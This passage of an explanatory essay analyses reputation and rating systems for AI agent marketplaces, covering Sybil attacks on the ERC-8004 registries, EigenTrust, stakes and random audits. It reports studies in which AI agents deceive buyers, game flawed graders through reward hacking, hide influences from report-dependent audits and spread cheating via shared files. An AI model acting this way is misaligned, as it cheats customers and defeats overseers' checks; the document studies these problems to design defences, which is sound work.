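AI agents could fix some of the problems with ratings. A buying agent can file a report after every deal with little effort, so a marketplace could require one and treat a missing report as a warning. The agent also has no reason to feel awkward about criticising a host it has met. But its report can include only the information it has when it files. It may give a pump supplier full marks for prompt delivery, and a mechanic may find a leaking seal six months later. A rating service for agents would therefore have to let buyers correct their agents' reports.

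Ratings can also change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) points out that user ratings are only a proxy for helpful conversation, and that models trained on such proxies learn to score well in unintended ways. A sales agent whose deployer tunes it on customer ratings could learn to charm customers until they leave a rating and to neglect what happens later. Its score would then rise while its service got worse, even if none of the reviews were fake.

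### One score for many tasks

Even complete and honest ratings can mislead when a service averages them into one number. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs. To see how strong this effect can be, suppose two suppliers' agents both handle easy orders for standard seals from stock and hard orders for custom seals made from a drawing.

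| | Standard seals | Custom seals | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 9 failures in 900 (1%) | 20 failures in 100 (20%) | 29 failures in 1,000 (2.9%) |
| Agent B | 1 failure in 200 (0.5%) | 40 failures in 800 (5%) | 41 failures in 1,000 (4.1%) |

Agent B is better at both kinds of job, but Agent A has the better overall score because it mostly avoids the hard ones. A marketplace that ranks agents by that score would send custom orders to Agent A, which is four times as likely as Agent B to fail at them. It would also give deployers a reason to turn difficult work away.

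*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each type of task and giving more weight to carefully checked work. In its example, a client needs a security audit of code that controls $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, measured by automated tests, and ten security jobs checked only by automated scanners. A newer agent has done 50 debugging jobs and 30 security audits, and expert reviewers approved 85% of the audits. A single score would favour the first agent. Under the proposed scheme, the debugging jobs don't count and the ten scanner-checked jobs count for little, so the client picks the second agent.

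That is the right choice between the two, but 30 audits is a short record. With an 85% success rate over so few jobs, the agent's true failure rate could still be about 30%. A client with $10 million at stake would be wise to inspect its work as well.

The main drawback of keeping separate records for each type of order is that each record contains less evidence. If the supplier's 3,000 clean deliveries fall evenly into 20 types, each type has only 150, and the highest plausible failure rate for each rises from 0.1% to 2%. A buyer can partly compensate by giving some weight to related tasks, as with deliveries made before a change of model, but again has to guess how much weight to give them.

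Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents carry signed credentials, each for a specific skill. A client that needs a legal translation could search for agents with a credential in that field from a respected body. Signatures would let agents take their records from one marketplace to another. To be useful, a credential for the supplier's agent would have to list at least the type of order, the number of jobs and failures, the date, the agent's version and the method of checking.

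Both proposals are untested, and neither removes the incentive to choose easy work. An agent could still accept only the simplest custom seals. A marketplace could record which jobs an agent turned down, or assign a few at random and publish those results separately. Chishti and colleagues also admit that the field has no shared vocabulary for checks and no agreed way to measure how strict they are. An agent may pass familiar tests without being able to do the work.

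A bad rating can be misleading too, if the agent did what its principal told it. Tomašev and colleagues want audits to distinguish an agent's own failures from malicious instructions. In the *BazaarBench* markets, the same models cheated about twice as often when their instructions told them to exploit other traders. When thousands of principals use the same agent in a marketplace, a buyer would want to know whether complaints about it cluster around a few of them.

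### How AI agents read ratings

Experiments with models from 2024 and 2025 suggest that software able to read every entry in a record doesn't automatically make better use of it than eBay's buyers did, who overlooked complaints that were one click away.

A buying agent may never compare suppliers' records, and an excellent record is of little use to a supplier whose offer arrives too late to be considered. In the *Magentic Marketplace* experiments, Bansal and colleagues found that buying agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, and almost never the third. Answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The simulation had no working rating system and no repeat dealings, so it can't show how agents use a real track record.

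Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, directly measured how ratings affect AI models' choices. They built a mock online shop that displayed eight products at a time. They generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, randomly varying positions, prices, average ratings, numbers of reviews and labels. They asked three models to choose something suitable for a typical person.

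For a product with a 10% chance of selection, an extra 0.1 stars in its rating raised that chance to 15.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, 16.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20.3% with GPT-4.1. With GPT-4.1, the extra 0.1 stars would have let a seller charge 67% more without losing sales.

Such a small difference is often due to chance. If individual ratings typically vary by about one star, the average ratings of two equally good products with 100 ratings each will differ by 0.1 stars or more about half the time. The agents did prefer products with more reviews, but Allouah and colleagues estimated that effect separately. Their results don't show whether an agent trusts a high average less when it comes from only a few people.

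In simpler tests, where one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical ones, Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it, but GPT-4.1 did not in about 15% of cases and GPT-4o did not in 72%. Irrelevant details also affected choices. With Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row raised a product's chance of being chosen about as much as an extra quarter of a star did. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an "Overall Pick" label from the shop raised that chance from 10% to 42.6%, so whoever awards such labels has more influence over that model's choices than most customers do.

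*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied markets in which GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. Sellers knew the quality of their goods, while buyers saw only the advertised quality and the seller's past thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A seller earned $4 on an honest high-quality sale and $6 by passing off a low-quality item as high-quality. Over five runs, an average of 45.8 sales per run, about 13% of the total, were deceptive. When sellers could also stake money on a claim being true, this fell to 14.0 sales, or 3%.

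The 13% figure is rough because the number of deceptive sales varied widely between runs. It was only 7 to 10 in later experiments where sellers could exchange messages, even though those messages put them under financial pressure. Still, buyers in the main experiment kept getting cheated although they could see every seller's rating counts.

A deployer can avoid some of these mistakes by having ordinary software process the records before the model sees the offers. The software can wait until several suppliers have replied, shuffle their order, select past deals that resemble the current one, and replace each supplier's star rating with the highest failure rate that is plausible given its record. The supplier with three failures in 3,000 deals would then rank above the one with none in 40. Instructions to the model may not be enough on their own, because when Allouah and colleagues told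 models to ignore position, items at the top of the page kept most of their advantage.

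## False ratings and invented customers

A record of 3,000 satisfied customers is no evidence that an agent is reliable if the supplier invented the customers. The rule of three and every other way of interpreting a record assume that the ratings come from separate customers who dealt with the agent. In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many customers to praise its own agent or criticize a rival's. A short program can open accounts and write reviews thousands of times in an afternoon, while a person working by hand has to do so one at a time.

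### An open registry for AI agents

The best-measured example is ERC-8004, a draft standard for registering and rating AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains (public ledgers that no single company controls). Its registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. By October, blockchain-based markets had more than 550,000 registered agent identities, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026).

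The standard defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes the agent and lists its services. The reputation registry holds ratings. The validation registry would hold the results of independent checks, such as a second run of the same job or an attestation from secure hardware.

The designers standardised how to record a rating and left others to work out what the ratings mean. In the first draft, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), they expected specialised scoring services, auditors and insurers to do that outside the blockchain. Under that draft, an agent had to authorise a customer's feedback when it accepted the job. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept this step but warned that Sybil attacks would still be possible. (A cheat's agent can simply authorise invented customers.)

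The contracts in use, which are the programs that run the registries, don't have this authorisation step. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, report that anyone except an agent's owner or authorised operators can rate it without evidence of a deal. The owner can get round this restriction by opening another account. One advantage of dropping the authorisation is that an agent can no longer block ratings from customers it expects to complain.

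### What the registries contained

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch of the registries to 13 May 2026. They found no validation registry in use on any of the three.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
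| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Accounts that gave ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Raters flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after their removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

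The second row counts services that agents declared, although the paper's abstract calls them live, so the share that worked may be even lower. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file. On BNB Smart Chain, most had a valid file, but 49,187 agents, almost all of them on that chain, shared the description "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation". Empty registrations aren't necessarily fraudulent. People reserve names they may use later, and one platform registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate accounts.

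Few agents on Ethereum had any ratings. OB-David's separate count up to 9 June, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that about 95% of agents had no raters, which agrees with the table. Base had far more ratings, but 11,800 of its 28,592 rated agents had no link to a file, so nobody could have learned from the registry what they did or how to hire them.

Raters can attach a payment record or a task number, but hardly any did. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether the raters on Base had ever paid anyone in USDC, a digital dollar, using the same method as the agent payment protocol x402. Only 6.2% had, and they supplied 5.1% of the ratings. Some of the others may have paid from another account or in another currency, or used a free service, so a missing payment doesn't prove that a customer was invented, but it leaves a buyer unable to tell whether the customer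 was real.

### Does shared funding prove a Sybil attack?

An account usually needs a little money for transaction fees before it can post a rating. Xiong and colleagues looked up who first sent money to each rater, and followed the trail further back if that sender was also a rater. They flagged raters whose trails led to the same account, even if the raters were on different blockchains. Once they removed those raters' ratings, 28,425 of the 34,461 rated agents (82%) had none left.

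Raters can also share a funding source for innocent reasons. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which may pay thousands of unrelated customers from one account. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders but don't mention excluding exchanges. This matters most on Ethereum, where the flagged raters averaged about three ratings each and the others about eleven. Cheats who discard accounts after brief use would produce that pattern, but so would ordinary customers of the same exchange.

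The evidence is much stronger where the raters also behaved alike. On BNB Smart Chain, one account had funded 20 raters who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all the ratings there. They gave a score of exactly 70 out of 100 in 73% of cases and posted 6,295 ratings in their busiest 24 hours. These were clearly not 20 independent customers. But someone cheating to promote their own agents would probably give them more than 70. Among agents on that chain that still had ratings after the removal, scores rose by a median of 9.1 points, whereas on Ethereum they fell by a median of 11.0. An automated testing service might have written many of the low ratings on BNB Smart Chain. In that case nobody was lying, but one opinion was still counted as if it came from 20 separate customers.

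The method also misses some cheats. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts never made another transaction. Because the method excludes contracts as funders, it would not have linked these accounts. A careful cheat could also fund each account separately from an exchange and hide among the exchange's other customers.

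Few of the ratings on Base seem to come from independent customers, which is enough to make the scores useless to a buyer. But it would be going too far to call nine in ten raters there frauds.

### What it costs to move a score

Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and buyers accept only agents with an average of at least t. The owner adds k invented ratings at the highest allowed value, V. The new average is (nm + kV)/(n + k). Setting this equal to t and solving for k gives

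k = n(t − m)/(V − t)

rounded up to a whole number. If an agent has ten ratings averaging 80 and needs 90 out of 100, its owner must add 10 × 10/10 = 10 top ratings. At the median fee that Xiong and colleagues measured on Base, $0.0027 per rating, this costs about $0.03. On Ethereum, where the median fee was $0.055, it costs $0.55.

The cost of faking a better score rises only in proportion to the number of honest ratings. An agent with 1,000 ratings would need 1,000 fakes for the same improvement, which would cost $2.70 on Base. Most real agents have only a handful of ratings, so they need few fakes. Xiong and colleagues found that one top rating was enough to bring the median agent to 90, and five or fewer were enough for 68% to 88% of agents, depending on the blockchain. There was little to gain, since the median agent with traceable payments on Base had received only $0.70, but that was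 still 259 times the cost of a fake rating.

This arithmetic assumes a maximum rating, but the contracts accept values up to 10^38, positive or negative, so a single rating can move an average to practically any value. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero. Even honest raters can distort an average this way. Of the 764 values above 100 on Base, 730 were labeled "revenues".

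An obvious fix is to cap each rating and use the median instead of the mean. The median is the middle rating, or halfway between the middle two if the number of ratings is even. The table shows how many fake ratings a cheat would need against ten identical honest ones on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Goal | Fakes needed to move the mean | Fakes needed to move the median |
|---|---|---|
| Raise ten ratings of 80 to a score of 90 | 10 | 10 |
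| Raise ten ratings of 80 to a score of 95 | 30 | 11 |
| Raise ten ratings of 80 to a score of 99 | 190 | 11 |
| Push ten ratings of 95 below a score of 90 | 1 | 10 |

The median resists sabotage much better than the mean. Adding one zero to ten ratings of 95 cuts the mean to 86.4 but leaves the median at 95. But once fake ratings outnumber honest ones, the median takes the value of the fakes. Eleven fake ratings of 100, which cost three cents in total, raise the median to 100, while the mean would stay below 100 however many were added. Both are cheap to manipulate as long as each extra rating costs a fraction of a cent.

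A scoring service that rewards agents for having more ratings can make the problem worse. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would combine an agent's ratings from several blockchains into one score out of 10,000. To penalise agents with few ratings, it halves the quality part of the score for an agent with one rating and gives full credit for 1,024 or more. It also adds 500 points for each blockchain where the agent has ratings, up to four blockchains. An agent with 30 real customers on one blockchain and an average rating of 95 would score about 5,460. Unless the reporters who feed ratings into the system filter out the fakes, an agent could score 7,500 by spending about $2.76 in fees on 1,024 invented ratings of 100 on Base.

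### The older market for fake reviews

Fake reviews cost much more on a large shopping site, but sellers still buy them. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed private Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers, and tracked about 1,500 Amazon products. Typically, a recruit bought the product, left a five-star review and got the price back from the seller, so Amazon saw a real purchase by a real person.

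The products' ratings and sales rose briefly. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, which suggests that many of the products were poor. Suppose such a seller refunds a $20 purchase, receives $17 from Amazon after a 15% commission, and spends $5 making and shipping the product. Each review then costs the seller $8, about 3,000 times the fee for a rating on Base.

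Sellers used the same pools of reviewers, so researchers could detect clusters of their products from public reviews. This is a useful precedent for agent registries, because a history of rating the same obscure agents is harder to explain away than a shared exchange.

Governments have also raised the risks for sellers. A US Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans buying or selling fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and allows penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The commission sent warning letters to ten companies in December 2025. Britain's ban took effect in April 2025, and the country's competition authority can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. Amazon says it blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024, though nobody outside the company can tell how many got through.

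Amazon can close a seller's account and withhold its money, and a regulator can usually find out who the seller is. Neither is easy on an open registry, where an account is a key that anyone can create and no operator can expel the people behind it.

### Proof of payment

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a real transaction. The registry would have to check the payment, because raters can currently enter anything in the payment-proof field. On Base, flagged raters supplied 92.6% of the ratings with a payment proof and the same percentage of those without any evidence.

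Even a genuine payment doesn't show that the customer is independent. The supplier can put $100 in an account it secretly controls, buy from its own agent, post a top rating and use the same $100 for the next fake sale. It loses only the transaction fees. If a marketplace takes a 5% commission, each fake $100 sale costs the supplier $5, and the ten fake ratings in the earlier example cost $50 instead of three cents. The supplier could reduce that cost by faking $1 sales instead, unless the marketplace weighted ratings by the amount paid. Honest suppliers would also pay the commission on every sale.

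Requiring proof of payment works better against false complaints. A supplier that wants to leave ten bad ratings on a rival has to place ten orders with it, and the rival keeps the profit. The requirement also reduces privacy, because a public payment record lets competitors see who buys from whom. It would also exclude ratings of free services.

### Giving trusted raters more weight

Another approach is to let anyone post ratings but count some raters for more. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, gives each rater influence in proportion to its own score. Each participant i divides its trust among the others in shares c(i,j) that add up to one. The system then repeatedly recalculates every score s:

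s(j) = (1 − a) × Σ s(i) × c(i,j) + a × p(j)

The sum runs over all raters i. In every round, the last term sends a fixed fraction a of all trust to a starting group p, ideally a few participants known to be honest. If nobody outside a ring of fake participants trusts any of them, they end up with a score of zero, however many there are.

The ring gains influence once one honest participant trusts it. Take a = 0.1, and suppose a rater with a score of 0.02 gives a tenth of its trust to a cheat's agent. The agent's score is 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.0018. Now the cheat adds one invented partner, and the two rate only each other. The agent gets back 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of its own score in each cycle, so its score rises to 0.0018/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.0095. One fake has multiplied it by more than five. (Thousands more would add nothing.)

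In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested EigenTrust in simulations. When cheats praised one another within a single type of work, their attack succeeded 14.1% of the time if customers chose at random. With EigenTrust, the rate fell to 3.9% if trust was initially placed in an honest group, but rose to 23.0% if it was initially spread evenly.

The method also failed when cheats built good reputations by writing code, with help from one another's ratings, and then did bad security reviews. With one EigenTrust score for all tasks, the attack succeeded 37.6% of the time, compared with 21.8% for random choice. A modified version that also confiscated stakes after proven fraud cut the attack's success rate to 2.9%, but its false-positive rate was 55%. Without confiscation, the attack succeeded 33.3% of the time, so nearly all the benefit depended on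 proof of fraud, which was assumed to be available in the simulation.

Somebody also has to choose the starting group of trusted raters, and that choice gives them great power over the market. New suppliers suffer if the trusted raters don't know their real customers, because honest praise from those customers then counts for no more than praise from fake ones.

### What the theory allows

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, proved that no useful score can resist Sybil attacks if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and treats all participants alike. A cheat can copy the whole network by inventing a counterpart for every participant and every rating. The cheat then owns a counterpart of the best-rated agent, which must get the same score because its pattern of ratings is identical. The proof assumes that the cheat can create as many identities and ratings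 as it likes for free.

The solution is to measure trust from a particular starting point, such as the buyer. Each participant's trust in another is like a pipe of limited width, and an agent's score is the amount of water that could flow to it from the buyer. A cheat can add any number of pipes among its own identities, but the flow can't exceed the total width of the pipes that lead from honest participants to the cheat. Cheng and Friedman showed that a cheat can't raise its score under such a rule by adding fake identities. EigenTrust lacks this property even with an honest starting group, because trust can circulate and be counted again, as it does in the two-member ring.

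The guarantee covers an agent's score but not its rank. A supplier on the path to a competitor can lower the competitor's score by cutting its own link. Scoring each agent by its single best path prevents this but ignores all other evidence. Honest participants can still trust a cheat by mistake, because the theorem only stops the cheat from multiplying the trust it has already won.

Another draft standard, Ethereum's *ERC-8107*, would also take the buyer's view into account. It would let agents publish signed endorsements of one another, but if an agent refused to rely on another, that refusal would override everyone else's endorsements in its own decisions.

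### Limiting the money at risk

AgentValve applies the flow idea to payments. Suppose the manufacturer trusts a toolmaker for up to $500, and the toolmaker trusts a supplier of pump seals for up to $200. The manufacturer can then pay the supplier up to $200 by this route, plus whatever other routes allow. The system sends the payment and reserves the same amount of trust on every link of the route, so no other buyer can rely on it at the same time. A good rating releases the reserved trust and creates a direct link from the manufacturer to the supplier, worth the price paid. A bad rating permanently destroys the reserved trust.

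If the supplier invents 10,000 customers, they all connect through the same $200 link. Zhang and colleagues simulated attacks of this size, and the amount at risk never exceeded the limit. It grew 10,000-fold under two simpler policies, which set trust in a group of sellers in proportion to its good ratings or reported payments. The limit follows mathematically from the design, so the simulations mainly confirm that the program implements it correctly.

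A payment over one direct link cost only about $0.04 to $0.21 in fees and took roughly three times as much computation as an ordinary transfer. Refused payments are a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network with 1,055 members from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026 and tried 100 payments of at most about $12 each. Even with the most generous routing limits they tested, only 50 went through. Another 44 would have failed under any limits, because there wasn't enough trust between buyer and seller. In denser simulated networks, with six links per member, nearly all payments succeeded under the same limits. The system therefore turns away the most business in young markets, where buyers know few sellers and need the most help judging strangers.

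New sellers can buy their first link from a founding member for a non-refundable fee equal to the trust they receive. A cheat who pays $200 can put $200 of other people's money at risk, so cheating only once is unprofitable. But the limit applies only to money at risk at one time. If no buyer complains before the deadline, the system restores the trust, and the next buyer can lose another $200. A supplier whose seals leak after six months could cheat many buyers this way. The scheme also assumes that the founding members are honest.

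Malicious buyers can also do damage by paying honest sellers, earning links to others and then leaving false complaints. For each dollar they pay honest sellers, they can destroy at most one dollar of trust on each remaining link of a route, or up to $5 of trust between honest participants when routes have at most six links.

### One customer, one voice

All these defences try to limit what fake identities can do. The alternative is to establish which identities belong to separate customers. Douceur (2002) proved in *The Sybil Attack*, which gave the attack its name, that participants in a large network can't realistically do this without a central authority to vouch for identities.

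Douceur considered requiring every identity to solve a puzzle that takes substantial computing power. An attacker with ten times the power of the weakest honest participant can then pass as ten participants. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can pass as any number by solving one puzzle after another. Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones also fails once the attacker controls as many accepted identities as the rules require. The tests would work only if all participants had nearly equal resources and were tested at the same time, which Douceur considered unrealistic. AgentValve is consistent with this result because it lets fake identities in and limits the money they can put at risk.

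A marketplace can act as the authority by verifying the principal behind each rater and counting all of a principal's ratings as one. If the manufacturer runs 200 purchasing agents, their 200 ratings then count as one customer's opinion. This prevents the supplier from posing as 200 customers, but it also discards information. A supplier with 3,000 deliveries to three large companies would be credited with only three ratings, although 3,000 deliveries are much better evidence of reliability than three. A marketplace could publish the number of customers and the number of deliveries, and let the buyer decide how to weigh them.

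Verification raises the price of a fake rating from a fraction of a cent to whatever a real person or company charges to lie. In the Facebook groups, many people will do it for a free product. If each charged $10, the ten ratings in the earlier example would cost $100, and lifting an agent with 1,000 ratings from 80 to 90 would cost $10,000. A buyer placing a $50 order could probably rely on either record. For a $5,000 order, ten verified customers would be too few, because a cheat could buy that record for $100 and profit from the first sale.

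## When the fear of losing a name deters misconduct

A supplier that has made 3,000 real deliveries can still use the trust it has earned to take one large payment and deliver nothing. Whether it does depends partly on what it would lose along with its reputation.

### Why honesty needs a profit margin

Economists worked out the basic argument before AI agents existed. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) considers sellers whose customers discover a product's quality only after buying it, and leave if it is poor. Suppose an order of good pump seals costs the supplier $400 to make, and an order of poor ones that look the same costs $300, so cheating gains $100 once. If the price is $400, the supplier would earn nothing on future honest orders, so it loses nothing when the customers it cheated leave. If the price is $405, each future order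 would earn $5, and it takes at least 20 of them to match the $100.

A good name deters cheating only if honest work is profitable. Shapiro (1983) explained why competition doesn't remove that profit. New sellers have to accept low prices until customers learn how good they are, and the higher price they charge later is the return on that investment. Purchasing agents that always take the lowest offer may therefore push a supplier's margin towards zero and leave it little reason to be honest.

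### What there is to lose and what there is to steal

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, apply this argument to AI agents whose controllers can drop a name and start again. (The controller is whoever decides how the agent behaves and keeps its income, usually the deployer.)

Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe an agent's reputation. The level is the agent's average rating, with recent ratings counting for more, and the maturity is the amount of recent evidence behind that rating. Together they determine v, the value of the business that customers entrust to the agent in each period. In the paper's numerical examples, v equals the maximum business the agent could attract multiplied by the square root of (level × maturity). An agent with a level of 0.9 gets 19% of that maximum when its maturity is 0.04 and 76% when its maturity is 0.64.

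In each period, the controller chooses whether its agent acts honestly or cheats. An honest agent earns a fee, f, on each dollar of business and pays for good service, which improves its future rating. A cheating agent takes a share θ of the money customers have entrusted to it. It then pays a reset cost, R, and continues from a worse position, often under a new name.

A marketplace can also require the agent to post a stake equal to a share *s* of the business. The agent forfeits the stake if it cheats. An honest agent still bears a holding cost of *a* per dollar staked, because it can't use that money for anything else.

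Cheating therefore brings in (θ − s)v − R in the current period, and honesty brings in (f − as)v. Leaving out the cost of good service, cheating pays better in that period when

[θ − f − s(1 − a)]v > R

Suppose the supplier's agent handles $10,000 of business per period and could steal half of it (θ = 0.5). Its fee is 5%, its stake is 20% of the business, and holding the stake costs 2% per period. Cheating brings in $3,000 before the reset cost, while honesty brings in $460. The left side of the inequality is the difference, $2,540, so cheating pays in that period unless the reset cost is higher. With no stake, the difference would be $4,500. If the reset cost were zero, the stake would have to be about 46% to remove the incentive to cheat.

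### How future income changes the answer

The one-period test understates how well honesty pays, because an agent that cheats also gives up future fees. How much those fees matter depends on β, the value today of a dollar that the agent will earn next period. Gatta and colleagues suggest a β close to 1 for agents whose customers arrive frequently. A controller that expects to shut down soon would have a much lower β.

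An agent that stays honest forever earns (f − as)v in every period, which is worth (f − as)v/(1 − β) today. The table compares this with cheating once and then staying honest under a new name. It uses the same fee, stake and theft share as before, a reset cost of $100, and a new name that attracts a constant $100 of business per period.

| Business per period | Honest, β = 0.95 | Cheat once, β = 0.95 | Honest, β = 0.8 | Cheat once, β = 0.8 |
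|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $920 | $287 | $230 | $218 |
| $10,000 | $9,200 | $2,987 | $2,300 | $2,918 |

With β = 0.95, honesty is worth about three times as much as cheating at either size. With β = 0.8, honesty is worth slightly more than cheating when the agent handles $1,000, but cheating is worth more above about $1,170, so the agent cheats when it handles $10,000. An impatient controller's agent therefore becomes less trustworthy as its reputation improves, even though every rating on its record is genuine.

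This is the paper's main point. A better reputation brings in more business, which raises both the future income that a cheat would lose and the amount it could steal today. If reputations change very slowly, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation when

(θ − s)(1 − β) > f − as

and shrinks when the inequality is reversed. In the example, the right side is 0.046. The left side is 0.015 for the patient controller and 0.06 for the impatient one, and the two sides are equal when β is about 0.85. Buyers can't look up a controller's β, and a plan to close the business next month doesn't appear in anyone's ratings.

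The assumption that business under a new name never grows favors honesty. If a cheat could rebuild $10,000 of business within seven periods, repeatedly cheating and rebuilding would be more profitable than honesty, even for the patient controller. Gatta and colleagues also prove that, if the value of any given reputation to the agent is held fixed, cheating becomes more attractive when more of the reputation survives it. A marketplace that only adds one bad rating to a long record may therefore deter less cheating than one that makes the cheat start from nothing.

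The computer solution of the full model used a fee of 6%, a theft share of 70% and a reset cost equal to 5% of the largest possible business. It gave the best choice for each combination of 300 levels and 300 maturities. Forcing cheats to start again, raising the stake and raising β each generally reduced the number of combinations in which cheating was the best choice. In one set of runs with very slow-moving reputations and β = 0.9, raising the stake eventually removed cheating altogether. The simple formula for where cheating starts closely matched the full solution in that case, but became less accurate as reputations changed faster. It is therefore only a rough guide in a young market, where a few ratings can greatly change an agent's standing.

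The model leaves out chance and uses no data from real markets. It also assumes that every cheater loses its stake and reputation, which is the hardest condition to meet in practice.

### What stakes cost honest agents

A stake deters misconduct only to the extent that someone can prove it. If customers could prove it in one case out of ten, the $2,000 stake in the example would cost a cheat only $200 on average, and the one-period gain from cheating would rise from $2,540 to $4,340. The honest agent would still pay the full holding cost. Seals that leak after six months are a problem because the marketplace must either hold the stake that long or return it before anyone knows about the leak.

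Lowering the standard of proof makes honest agents lose money to false accusations. In the *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* simulations, the scheme that confiscated stakes had a false-positive rate of 55%.

Even an honest agent that nobody accuses has to pay to maintain its stake. In the example, holding $2,000 costs it $40 per period, or 8% of its $500 in fees. The 46% stake that removes the one-period temptation would cost about $92, or 18% of its fees. A large company can borrow the money more cheaply than a new one, so stakes probably favour established suppliers.

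Gatta and colleagues found that larger stakes can lower the quality of honest work, though they proved this only for agents that never cheat. When holding the stake reduces the profit on each sale, an agent gains less from attracting more business, so it has less reason to spend money on improving its ratings. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

Requiring a stake can also weaken deterrence, because the holding cost reduces all future honest income and therefore what a cheat gives up. If a exceeds 1 − β, raising the stake can make cheating more tempting for an agent with a lot of business. In the model, this never turns an honest agent into a cheat when reputations change very slowly and the fee exceeds the holding cost. A marketplace that demanded a stake so large that honest work lost money could encourage cheating, but the paper leaves that case for later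 research. Paying interest on stakes would reduce all of these problems.

### Checking a random sample

A buyer or marketplace can make misconduct more likely to come to light by inspecting some deals at random. Suppose cheating on one deal gains g, getting caught costs S, and the inspector checks a share p of deals. An agent that cares only about its average profit will stay honest if

pS ≥ g

The cost of being caught, S, includes any stake and the future income that the agent would lose along with its name. If the gain from cheating, g, is $100 and S is $2,000, checking one deal in 20 is enough. At $5 per check, this costs an average of 25 cents per deal, compared with $5 for checking every one. If a check catches only half of all cheats, checks must be twice as frequent.

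If S is only $50, no rate of checking is enough, because an agent that is certain to be caught still comes out $50 ahead by cheating. This assumes the buyer checks after paying. A buyer can still protect itself by inspecting every order before it pays, but then it must pay for full inspection again.

The formula treats a rare check with a heavy penalty as equal to a frequent check with a light one. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* while training small language models. The models earned rewards from a flawed automatic grader, so they could score well without giving better answers. A more reliable grader replaced the scores on a random share of answers and penalized the model when the original score was far too high. The researchers varied how often these checks happened, using larger penalties when checks were rarer so that the average penalty stayed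 the same. Raising the rate from 2% to 20% made AI judges prefer the trained model's answers about 4 percentage points more often. Rare checks with severe penalties did only slightly better than no checks.

A model in training probably learns little from rare penalties because it seldom receives them, whereas a human controller can read the rules and worry about a fine that nobody has ever paid. Frequent, mild checks therefore seem safer if the aim is to influence both the AI system and its controller.

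The agent also shouldn't be able to influence which deals the inspector picks. If a marketplace checks only orders above $1,000, the supplier can cheat on orders of $990. When Wang and colleagues aimed audits at suspicious answers, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold, which is a faint sign of this problem. Their random audits worked equally well with the same number of checks.

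Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a clearer response in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. They asked five commercial models to report which parts of a question had influenced their answers. Under one rule, the checks concentrated on whatever a model reported as important, so a model could avoid them by reporting nothing. When the prompt spelled out the payoffs, the models almost always hid the influences under this rule and reported them truthfully when the checks didn't depend on the report. Zhang and colleagues recommend that at least a small share of checks not depend on anything the checked party says. An inspector could still aim the rest at deals that look suspicious.

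### Thirty copies under one name

Random checks work less well when many copies of an agent share a name. Suppose 30 copies of the supplier's agent each cheat a different customer on the same afternoon. Together they gain $3,000, but the supplier can lose its name, which is worth $2,000, only once. The supplier still makes a net gain of $1,000 even if an inspector catches every copy.

A company would have trouble getting 30 human salespeople to cheat its customers, since any of them might refuse or warn a customer. Thirty copies of an AI agent run on the same model and instructions, so changing one line in the prompt could make them all cheat. Cheating could also spread without a plan, since Vaid found that AI agents often copied it from one another's shared files.

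If n copies cheat at once and an inspector checks each deal with probability p, the chance that they all escape is (1 − p)^n. Deterrence then requires

[1 − (1 − p)^n]S ≥ ng

The table gives the share of deals an inspector has to check when each copy gains $100 and the name is worth $2,000.

| Copies cheating at once | Total gain | Share of deals to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 5% |
| 10 | $1,000 | 6.7% |
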